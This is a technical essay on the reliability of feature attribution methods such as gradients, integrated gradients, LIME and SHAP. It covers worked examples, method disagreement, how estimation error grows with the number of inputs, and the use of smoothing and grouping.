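# Reliability of Feature Attribution Methods in High-Dimensional Models

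## What feature attribution measures and what reliability means

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made of *d* features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a news item, the columns of a loan application) and returns a number, such as the probability that an applicant will default. An attribution method gives each feature a score that represents its contribution to that number. The *d* scores are a local explanation because they concern one prediction rather than the model's overall behaviour. Organisations in lending, healthcare and public services use such explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned and to show that they comply with regulation (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

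"Contribution" has no single agreed definition. Each method uses its own formula, so how much we can trust a score depends on both whether the formula fits the question and how accurately a computer can evaluate it.

### The main families of methods

Write *f* for the model and *x* for the input. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature *i* changes slightly:

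$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through a neural network yields all *d* gradient scores. However, the gradient describes the function only near *x*, which can mislead. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve is nearly flat there.

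Most other methods compare *x* with a baseline *x′*, a value or sample of values that stands in for a feature treated as absent. Common choices are zeros, the average of the training data, a blurred copy of the image, or rows drawn from the training set. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

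For the flattening curve above, with baseline 0, this gives the full 0.993. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Leave-one-out, which image researchers call occlusion, replaces one feature by its baseline value and records the drop in output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

Shapley-based methods look at every combination of features. A coalition *S* is a subset of features that keep their own values while the baseline fills in the rest, and a value function *v* gives each coalition a number, usually the model's expected output. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, is

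$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Feature *i*'s score is the average change in the output when it is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on one at a time. The formula is the only one that meets four conditions together: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores of a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores. Exact calculation requires evaluating 2^d coalitions for d features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, or 1,048,576 coalitions, so for larger inputs software generally has to sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

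LIME fits a simple linear model around one input. It makes many copies of *x* with some features switched off, records which ones in a mask *z* of ones and zeros, runs the model on every copy, and chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

where x_z is the masked copy and the weight π is larger for copies that resemble *x*. Usually there is also a penalty that keeps the explanation short. The coefficients are the scores.

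Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, share this linear form. They proposed Shapley values as the common standard under the name SHAP. Their KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with one particular weight,

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of features that the mask keeps, and with the fit forced through the baseline and the full input. Run over all masks, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. In practice it runs over a sample of them. The uniqueness result also leaves the value function open, and that choice turns out to matter a great deal.

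### One example by hand

The three-input model f = x₁ + x₂·x₃ outputs 2 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0), which leaves a difference of 2 to divide among the inputs. One unit comes from x₁ alone, and the other appears only when x₂ and x₃ are both 1.

The partial derivatives are 1, x₃ and x₂, so the gradient at the input is (1, 1, 1). Leave-one-out gives the same list, since setting any one input to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both lists sum to 3 because each includes the product's contribution of 1 twice, under x₂ and under x₃.

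Integrated gradients follows the path (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is α, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the full attribution is (1, 0.5, 0.5). The Shapley value of x₂ is the average change in output when x₂ is added, taken over the six possible orders of the features. Adding x₂ raises the output by 1 in the three orders where x₃ is already present and leaves it unchanged in the other three, so the Shapley value is also 0.5.

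LIME's scores depend on how it weights the masks. Suppose a mask's weight is the product of *p* for each feature it keeps and 1 − *p* for each feature it removes. A least-squares fit over the eight masks then gives scores of exactly (1, *p*, *p*). Equal weights (*p* = 0.5) reproduce the Shapley scores. Raising *p* towards 1 gives more weight to copies close to the input and moves the scores towards the gradient's.

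*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's pure effect (what it does when every other feature is absent) from its partial effect (the Shapley value) and its full effect (leave-one-out). The pure effects here are (1, 0, 0), because neither x₂ nor x₃ has any effect alone.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out (full effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
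| LIME with *p* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley value, KernelSHAP over all masks (partial effect) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pure effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. The rows differ because the methods define contribution differently, and no experiment on the model could show which definition is right.

If the baseline changes to (0, 1, 0) while the model and input stay the same, integrated gradients, Shapley, leave-one-out and the pure effect now all give (1, 0, 1). Because x₂ is already 1 in the baseline, its score falls to zero and x₃ receives the whole unit, even though the model still multiplies by x₂.

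### The disagreement problem

Such differences are common on real models and are known as the disagreement problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and 24 thought raw scores could not be compared across methods.

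The same team then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. For a news classifier that used words as features, most pairs of methods placed less than 10% of their top 11 words at the same rank. The methods disagreed less on COMPAS, a seven-feature table of criminal defendants, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may worsen as the number of features grows.

The comparison supports that only weakly. The text model was a different kind of network from the tabular ones, and part of the contrast would appear even if the lists were random. Two random top-five lists from seven features share 71% of their entries on average, and always at least three. Two random lists of 11 words from a text of about 44 share 25% on average.

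In the image results, agreement between methods varied with the unit they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input), which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two comparisons also used different methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to the units alone.

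In an online study by the same team, 86% of responses showed that when two lists conflicted, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) made agreement between explainers a training objective, so that developers can reduce disagreement. This produces a different model whose explanations conflict less, but it does not show that the lists the explainers now agree on are correct.

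Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreement between methods is not evidence about the model. They hold that a conflict between two methods is informative only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution (the rule for generating altered inputs), because "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output number over the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They treat a conflict that remains after these checks as real.

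The older data fit this reading fairly well. On the COMPAS models, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between methods with related formulas. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient-times-input, which is a one-step approximation of integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Agreement was poor between these two pairs, whose formulas are unrelated. Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because the team ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended.

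In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) assume that a unique faithful attribution exists, and infer from conflicting results that some methods must be unfaithful. The three-input example is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because a product of two inputs doesn't determine how to split the credit between them. The split becomes unique only when someone imposes conditions such as Shapley's.

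Some disagreement between methods is useful. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods treat absent features the same way, their scores differ only by interactions, the parts of the output that depend on several features jointly. In the example, subtracting the pure effects from the full effects gives (0, 1, 1), which identifies the two inputs that the model multiplies. A loan applicant who receives only one list of scores, with no definition, cannot make this comparison.

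### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

Papers use "high-dimensional" for three situations, and each creates its own difficulty.

Attributions are harder to compute and interpret when an input has many features. The number of coalitions, or subsets of features, doubles with each added feature, and 10,000 scores are too many for a person to inspect. The number of features depends on the unit, so the same photograph may have a few dozen features if they are regions or many thousands if they are pixels.

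When a dataset has more features than training examples, as in genetics, attributions can be unreliable because many different models fit the data about equally well. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) covers an extreme case, with molecular measurements from thirteen coral samples. Its gradient-based feature rankings came mainly from the network's random initial weights. The selected features overlapped more when those weights stayed the same and the training samples changed than when only the random seed changed. Even the larger overlap was only 0.13 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the selections are identical.

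Strongly correlated features can also cause difficulty, even when there are only two, because of how the value function fills in absent features. An interventional value function fills them in without regard to the features present, so it can produce off-distribution inputs, which are combinations unlike anything in the training data. A conditional value function fills them in with values that are likely given the features present.

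Herbinger and colleagues use the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x₄ is distributed around x₃ with variance 1. At x₄ = 1, the interventional pure effect of x₄ is 2. The conditional pure effect is about 2.76 because x₃ is more likely to be 1 than −1 when x₄ = 1, and the conditional effect includes the expected contribution of x₃. The interventional effect suits someone debugging the model, while the conditional effect suits someone asking what knowing x₄ reveals about the prediction.

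A gene-expression study typically has many inputs, correlation between them, and too few examples. An image classifier trained on a million photographs also has many inputs, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but it has enough examples.

### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model does when its inputs change. Stability is how little the scores change when something that should not matter changes. The vocabulary is not settled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found one property called robustness, stability and even fidelity in different papers.

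Faithfulness is always relative to a set of changes to the inputs. In the three-input example, removing x₂ alone lowers the output by 1, which matches its leave-one-out score in the list (1, 1, 1) but is twice its Shapley score in the list (1, 0.5, 0.5). Removing x₂ and x₃ together also lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of their Shapley scores, while their leave-one-out scores add up to 2. The results of faithfulness tests on large models also depend on which changes are tested.

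A stable explanation can be worthless. Adebayo and colleagues, as summarised by Sarpong and Commey, found that guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for images, produces nearly the same picture after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Instability can come from the model rather than the method. If the model's output changes sharply around an input, faithful scores will also change sharply, although Subhash and colleagues point out that some explanations change faster than the model does.

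An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, which is separate from whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water, which would look like a mistake to a person. A map that highlights the hull would look right and score well against a hand-drawn outline of the boat, but it would be wrong about the model. Human agreement therefore cannot replace a test on the model itself.

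### Where variation comes from

Two attributions for what looks like the same prediction can differ for five reasons.

| Source | What differs between two runs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's sampling | The random masks or baseline rows | Model, input, definition of the score |
| The baseline | The values that stand in for absent features | Model, input |
| The input | A small edit to *x* | Model, method |
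| The training run | Seed, data split or training settings | Task, input, method |
| Output noise | The model's answer to an identical input | Model, input, method |

Only the explainer's sampling produces estimation error in the strict sense, meaning a gap between the score as defined and the score as computed. This gap can be large. Hwang and colleagues describe a credit model that refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

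Changing the baseline changes the question an attribution answers, as the move to (0, 1, 0) did above. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with flood detection in radar images, notes that with a constant baseline, a region whose values happen to equal the baseline can get a low score even when it is important.

Sampling error is easy to confuse with the effect of baseline choice, because SHAP software usually draws its baseline at random from the training data. Hwang and colleagues distinguish the two by which Shapley value is being estimated. A hundred random rows only approximate the full training set, so differences between draws count as error. A baseline condensed into a few cluster centres defines a different Shapley value, so repeated runs can agree closely and still differ from the value for the full data.

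Variation in explanations that arises from the training run is due to the model, not the attribution method. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) isolates this variation by using logistic regression, for which SHAP is deterministic, so any difference between two SHAP explanations must come from the fitted models. LIME adds sampling variation even for logistic regression.

Output noise arises mostly with language models, which can return different text for the same prompt. The quantity that the scores are supposed to explain is then random, so a single run of the model is not enough to determine it.

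## How attribution error grows with the number of inputs

LIME and the Shapley methods estimate their scores from a limited number of model calls, and short calculations show how the error in those estimates changes with the number of inputs, *d*. Gradient methods use the network's derivatives instead of such a sample, and their scores change with *d* because the derivatives do.

### LIME and distance

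LIME's weighting by closeness works only if some altered copies are much closer to the input than others. Suppose LIME makes each copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every feature. The squared distance from the input to a copy is then a sum of *d* squared noise terms, with mean *d* and variance 2*d*. Its standard deviation relative to its mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

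or 45% for ten inputs and 4.5% for a thousand. With a thousand inputs, almost every copy is about equally far away.

A copy at distance D usually gets the weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where the width ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Accounts of the software's default width differ, so the table starts from ν = 0.75√d, which gives a copy at the average distance a weight of 0.41 for any *d*. The last column instead uses a fixed width of 1 and shows how many equally weighted copies would carry as much information as 10,000 weighted ones.

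| Inputs | Relative spread of squared distance | Weights one standard deviation either side of the mean, width 0.75√d | Effective copies out of 10,000, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 0.28 to 0.61 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.33 to 0.52 | 130 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.36 to 0.47 | under 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.40 to 0.43 | under 1 |

With ten inputs, LIME gives a perturbed copy near the original example about twice the weight of a far one. With a thousand, the near copy gets only 8% more weight, so the fit is practically an unweighted regression over the whole sampling distribution and is no longer meaningfully local. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the default kernel width as 0.75d, where d is the number of inputs. That width would flatten the weights further, to about 0.999 each at d = 1,000.

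A narrow kernel keeps the explanation local but gives most perturbed copies of the example so little weight that the regression has almost no data to fit. Garreau and von Luxburg calculated that the mean weight for an example at the centre of the training data is (ν²/(ν² + σ²))^(d/2), where ν is the kernel width, σ is the standard deviation of each feature and d is the number of inputs. If ν equals σ, the mean weight halves with every two extra inputs. It is 1/32 at d = 10 and about 10⁻¹⁵ at d = 100, where a single copy that happens to fall close to the example can dominate the regression.

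For tables, LIME usually measures distance more coarsely. It divides each feature into four bins at its quartiles. For each copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and records a 1 if the bin matches the original's and a 0 otherwise. The squared distance is the number of zeros, and each feature produces a zero with probability 3/4. The relative spread of the squared distance falls to 1/√(3d), or 18% for ten features and 1.8% for a thousand, so the coarser scale makes the concentration worse.

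Flat weights do less harm when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that each LIME coefficient for such a model converges to the corresponding partial derivative times a constant. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise that shrinks as 1/√n with *n* copies. The proof assumes that the copies are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

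But the constant differs between features and depends on the kernel width and the bin edges. In their example, the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further unused features, the two derivatives have equal size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. For a very wide kernel, the formula reduces to the feature's average inside the input's bin minus its average outside. For a standard normal feature, this difference is 1.70 if the value lies in the top quartile and 0.43 if it lies just above the mean. Two features with the same derivative can therefore get scores that differ fourfold because of where the bins end.

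The constant can even be zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width in their example from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. This happens when the weighted average of the copies is at the middle of the input's bin. The feature then has the same average inside the bin as outside, so knowing whether a copy is in the bin does not help predict the output. They also showed that the fitted model's output at the input itself generally differs from the real model's, and that using more copies does not remove this error. Their experiments used 10 and 13 features, so they test the formulas but not LIME's behaviour in high dimensions.

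*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes a credit-scoring model trained on 100 variables. The model used gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees. It predicted well, but LIME gave many variables low and almost equal scores. Visani and colleagues blame the kernel, which LIME applies before it selects variables.

That is probably only part of the cause. In a linear model, an unweighted fit with enough copies still separates useful features from useless ones. The trees may have relied on many variables about equally, and sampling noise may have hidden any differences. The example has only one model and no known right answer, so it isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

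Sampling noise does get worse as *d* grows, because the same variation in the output has to cover more coefficients. With equal weights and many more copies than features, the typical coefficient divided by its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

where R² is the share of the output's variance that the linear fit explains. With 5,000 copies and R² = 0.1, this ratio is 7.5 for ten inputs, 2.4 for a hundred and 0.7 for a thousand. In the last case, the typical score is smaller than its own error. The number of copies must grow in proportion to *d* to hold the ratio constant.

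### Shapley values and sampled coalitions

A hundred inputs have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ coalitions, which would take some 40 quadrillion years to evaluate at a million model calls per second. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) tests budgets of 5 to 160 coalitions per input. For 100 inputs, that is at most 16,000 coalitions, or about one in 10²⁶. Such a small sample can still give accurate scores, because the error of an average depends on how much the sampled values vary and how many there are, and hardly at all on the fraction of the total that they cover.

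Evaluating a coalition can take more than one model call. If the value function averages the output over 100 baseline rows, 10,000 coalitions require a million calls. Using fewer rows reduces the number of calls but adds noise to every coalition's value.

In KernelSHAP's regression, each sampled coalition is one row. If the output were a sum of separate contributions from the d inputs, the fit would be exact once the sample contained d − 1 linearly independent coalitions. Interactions between inputs cause the error because they leave residuals that additive scores cannot remove, and these residuals differ slightly from one sample of coalitions to the next.

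Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, derived the size of the sampling error for large samples. The estimate is approximately normal around the true Shapley value, with variance *T*/*n*, where *n* is the number of sampled coalitions and *T* depends on the squared residuals. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many coalitions. A practitioner can estimate *T* from the sample and attach a standard error to every score.

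The formula was tested on a four-player game by repeating the estimation 1,000 times at sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. Predicted and observed errors already agreed at 256. But four players have only 16 coalitions, so even the smallest sample covered most of them many times. The test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the formula is for a model with a thousand inputs and a sample of a few thousand coalitions.

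#### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the features it leaves out. In the earlier model x₁ + x₂·x₃, whose output is 2 for the full input, one such pair is enough to calculate the exact Shapley value of x₁ or x₂. The coalition containing only x₂ gives 0 and its complement, x₁ and x₃, gives 1, so the Shapley value of x₂ is half of (0 + 2 − 1), or 0.5. The coalition containing only x₁ and its complement each give 1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is half of (1 + 2 − 1), or 1.

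Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if the value function contains no interactions among three or more features, any d − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements yield exact Shapley values for d features. For a thousand inputs, that is 1,998 coalitions plus the baseline and the full input. If different sets of paired coalitions give different scores, the value function must contain such higher-order interactions.

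For more complicated models, Mayer and Wüthrich proved that *n* pairs never have a larger variance than *n* single coalitions. But *n* pairs need twice as many evaluations, so the proof does not show that pairing is more accurate for the same number of evaluations. In Musco and Witter's experiments, which held that number equal, pairing reduced the squared error of their method by a factor of about four or more in every setting they tried.

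Another estimator, PermutationSHAP, switches features on one at a time in a random order, then repeats this in reverse order. In Mayer and Wüthrich's example with ten players, it was more accurate per sample than paired KernelSHAP. However, each of its samples takes 2d evaluations instead of two, and KernelSHAP was more accurate after the comparison was adjusted for this difference.

#### What Leverage SHAP guarantees

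A formula for large samples does not tell a user how many coalitions are enough. Musco and Witter address this with Leverage SHAP, which changes how KernelSHAP picks coalitions. They use leverage scores, which measure how much influence each row can have on a regression. Computing 2^d of these scores directly would defeat the purpose, but Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of size *s* has the leverage score

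$$\ell = \binom{d}{s}^{-1}$$

Leverage SHAP picks a coalition size between 1 and d − 1 uniformly at random, where d is the number of inputs, and then picks a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions more often. With 100 inputs, about 20% of its samples contain either exactly one feature or all but one, compared with 2% under Leverage SHAP.

The guarantee states that about d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) evaluations, up to a constant factor, are enough to ensure with probability 1 − δ that

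$$\|Z\tilde\phi - y\|^2 \le (1+\epsilon)\,\|Z\phi - y\|^2$$

Here φ is the list of exact Shapley values and φ̃ the estimate, while *Z* and *y* hold the weighted coalitions and their outputs. Both sides measure how badly a list of additive scores fits the model over all coalitions. The inequality thus bounds the regression's misfit, while a user would want to know the error in the scores. Musco and Witter convert one into the other:

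$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

γ is the part of the regression's target that the exact Shapley values don't fit, divided by the part they do. It is zero for an additive model and grows with interactions. For x₁ + x₂·x₃ it is 3, so ε = 0.01 allows a relative error of up to √0.03, or about 17%. γ is unknown until the Shapley values are computed. In Musco and Witter's experiments, every regression-based method became less accurate as γ rose.

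The bound limits the total squared error over all features, so it constrains individual scores and rankings less tightly. Suppose a model has a thousand inputs, of which ten have a true score of 0.1 each and the rest have zero. With εγ = 0.01, one of the zero-score features could receive a score of 0.03 within the bound, nearly a third of the score of a feature that matters. The theorem also takes the value function as given, so it can't be used to choose a baseline.

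The same algebra gives a rough rate for the growth of the error with *d*. Suppose the additive fit misses the model's output by a typical amount *r* at every coalition size. With *m* evaluations, the typical error of one score is then of the order

$$r\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{m}}$$

With the same number of model evaluations, going from 100 to 1,000 inputs raises the absolute error in each score by only about 20%. But if the same total output is shared among ten times as many features, the average score is ten times smaller, and the error relative to it is about 12 times larger. Restoring the original relative error takes roughly 150 times as many evaluations. If ten features account for the whole output in both models, the relative error on those ten rises by only about 20%. The difficulty therefore comes more from having many small scores than from the number of coalitions.

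Musco and Witter compared estimates with exact Shapley values on eight datasets, using tree models because their exact values can be computed quickly. With ten model evaluations per input, errors were largest on the Communities dataset, where the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP library and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Taking square roots gives typical relative errors of about 34%, 15% and 12%. Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP came from pairing samples and sampling without replacement, which the SHAP library already does.

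The trees had a maximum depth of four, so no tree could combine more than four features. A deep network has no such limit and could have a much larger γ. The experiments also used a version of Leverage SHAP that fixes the number of coalitions of each size. Musco and Witter believe their guarantee extends to this version but have not proved it. They note that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved a finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP as well.

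### Gradients in large networks

Gradients have no sampling error, but they can mislead where a model's output flattens, as it did for 1 − e^(−5x). This flattening, called saturation, becomes more likely when many inputs support the same answer. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 for every active input and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function. With ten active inputs, the gradient for each is 0.02. With a hundred, the total is 10, the probability is 0.99995, and each gradient drops to 0.0000045.

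The inputs still matter, since removing all of them would lower the probability to 0.5. Integrated gradients gives each of the hundred inputs 0.005, because its path crosses the steep part of the curve. Taking the gradient of the total before the logistic step also avoids the problem here. In this model, saturation shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. In a deep network, inner units can saturate separately, which can also change the ranking.

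Shattering is a different problem, in which the gradient at one input barely predicts the gradient at a slightly different input, so a map of gradients looks like random noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) cites a 2017 finding by Balduzzi and colleagues that gradients approach white noise as networks get deeper. This effect depends on depth rather than *d*. Image models often have both many layers and many inputs, but a deep network with few inputs can also have shattered gradients.

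There is a proof about *d* itself, from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from one neuron with *d* inputs. Programmers usually give its initial weights a variance proportional to 1/d, so that the output keeps the same scale for any number of inputs. Each weight, and hence each partial derivative, then has a typical size of 1/√d. The sum of the absolute values, called the ℓ₁ norm, grows as

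$$d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rate holds for the loss gradient (the derivative of the training error with respect to the inputs) in deep networks of fully connected or convolutional layers. The proof requires random, independent weights with standard initial variances and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. It does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

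Training breaks these assumptions, so they also ran experiments. They enlarged small CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The ℓ₁ norm still grew in proportion to √*d*. Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth and, when strong enough, stopped it, but it also reduced accuracy. Copying pixels isolates the effect of *d* because it adds inputs without adding information, whereas real photographs with more pixels usually contain more detail. The dependence on *d* was much the same when larger photographs were shrunk instead.

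In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as image resolution rises. They leave open whether the cause is geometry and data or the design of the networks.

The theorem bears only indirectly on attributions. An attacker can push every pixel in its most damaging direction, so the absolute derivatives add up. Random changes of the same size per pixel mostly cancel, and their combined effect on the neuron does not grow with *d*. Multiplying every derivative by the same number does not change how features rank. Whether an attribution map changes under a small edit depends on how fast the gradient itself changes, which the theorem does not cover.

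One consequence does carry over to attributions, at least before training. Suppose the single neuron has 150,528 inputs, the number of colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and each input is 1 or −1. The products of gradient and input add up to an output with a magnitude of about 1, while their absolute values add up to about 310. The positive and negative scores cancel almost completely, so a summary that drops the signs would describe something quite different from the output. Trained networks need not behave this way, but this example shows that scores can add up to the correct output and still be hard to interpret.

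Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that average gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew with *d*. People usually want explanations for new inputs, so checking gradients on training images could underestimate how large they are in use.

### Smoothing the gradient

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a different function, namely the model after blurring with the same noise. Blurring acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

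$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

The function x + 0.1·sin(50x) shows why averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input helps. The sine term changes the output by at most 0.1, but it makes the gradient swing between −4 and 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 shrinks the sine term by a factor of about 270,000 and leaves a gradient of about 1, which fairly describes the overall trend.

Smoothing blurs sharp rules as well as irrelevant ripples. Suppose a credit model's score jumps by 1 when the debt ratio crosses 0.4. For an applicant at 0.3, a slight change in the ratio has no effect, so the exact gradient is zero, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives a slope of 2.4. This slope indicates that a threshold is near but misstates the effect of a small change. A model may also rely on fast changes, as when a classifier responds to fine texture, and smoothing then hides the real reason for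 a prediction.

SmoothGrad has the same distance problem as LIME. Noise of 0.1 per value moves a photograph with 150,528 values a distance of about 39, and nearly all the noisy copies lie at about that distance. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients over a thin shell around the photograph and rarely samples anything closer. The average also has sampling error: with 50 copies, its standard deviation is about 14% of that of a single copy's gradient.

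Myana and colleagues build the smoothing into integrated gradients instead. Their method, entropy-regularized integrated gradients or ERIG, follows the path from the baseline to the input and shares out each small change in the output among the features. Feature *i*, with gradient gᵢ at that step, receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls the smoothing. A small τ gives most of the change to the few features with the largest gradients, and a large τ divides it almost equally. Since the shares add up to 1, the scores still add up to the total change in output.

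Myana and colleagues split the effect of a small edit to the input into two parts, one from the change in the model's output and one from the change in the shares. They proved that an upper bound on the part from the shares falls in proportion to 1/τ. In tests on six image classifiers, the largest change in ERIG's map under small random edits was 31 to 200 times smaller than for the next-best method. This comparison uses absolute changes, so it can favour maps with small scores. When the changes were divided by the size of the scores, ERIG's was 1.4 to 13 times smaller.

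As τ grows, every feature's score approaches the total change divided by *d*, a value that is very stable but contains no information about individual features. Myana and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and found that τ of about 3 worked well across several networks. On tests that rank pixels and then remove or reveal them, ERIG performed about as well as the best alternative, so it gained stability without an obvious loss in ranking quality.

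The best τ may still depend on *d*, because the shares depend on gᵢ²/τ, and in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis gᵢ² shrinks as 1/d in an untrained network. If trained networks follow the same pattern, a τ that suits small images would flatten the scores of large ones.

SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients in the same comparison. When Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in order of their scores, SmoothGrad's order raised the classifier's confidence less on all six networks. For ResNet101, the averages were 0.18 for SmoothGrad and 0.40 for integrated gradients. This fits the worry that smoothing erases useful detail, but smoothing may not explain the whole gap, because only integrated gradients uses a baseline.

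### How grouping and sparsity help

Most of these calculations treat every input as a separate and roughly equal source of variation, but real inputs often have more structure. If LIME's copies followed the correlations in the data, the relevant count would be the independent directions in which the data vary. A table with 1,000 columns that vary in only ten equally important directions would have the same 45% distance spread as a ten-column table. But standard LIME for tables draws each feature independently, as Visani and colleagues describe, so it does not benefit from correlations in the data.

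Grouping features reduces *d*. Dividing a photograph into 50 regions raises LIME's relative distance spread under Gaussian noise from 0.4% to 20%, and ten coalitions per region comes to only 500 in total. Grouping can also help gradient methods. Each region contains about 3,000 colour values, and if the errors in their scores are independent, summing the scores improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 55. Taking absolute values before summing loses this benefit because the errors can no longer cancel.

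Grouping pixels into regions changes what the scores measure. It hides which pixels within a region matter, and it can change how credit is divided between regions. For the product x₁·x₂·x₃, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If x₁ and x₂ form one group, the group gets 1/2, although their separate scores add up to 2/3. Group scores are guaranteed to equal the sums of their members' scores only when no interaction involves more than two features.

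Attribution scores are more reliable when only a few inputs affect the output. In the LIME calculation with 5,000 copies and a thousand inputs, the typical score was smaller than its error. If only 20 of those inputs affect the output, their scores are on average five times as large as their errors, and a user can pick them out. The explanation is still not local, because LIME computes its weights from distances over all thousand inputs.

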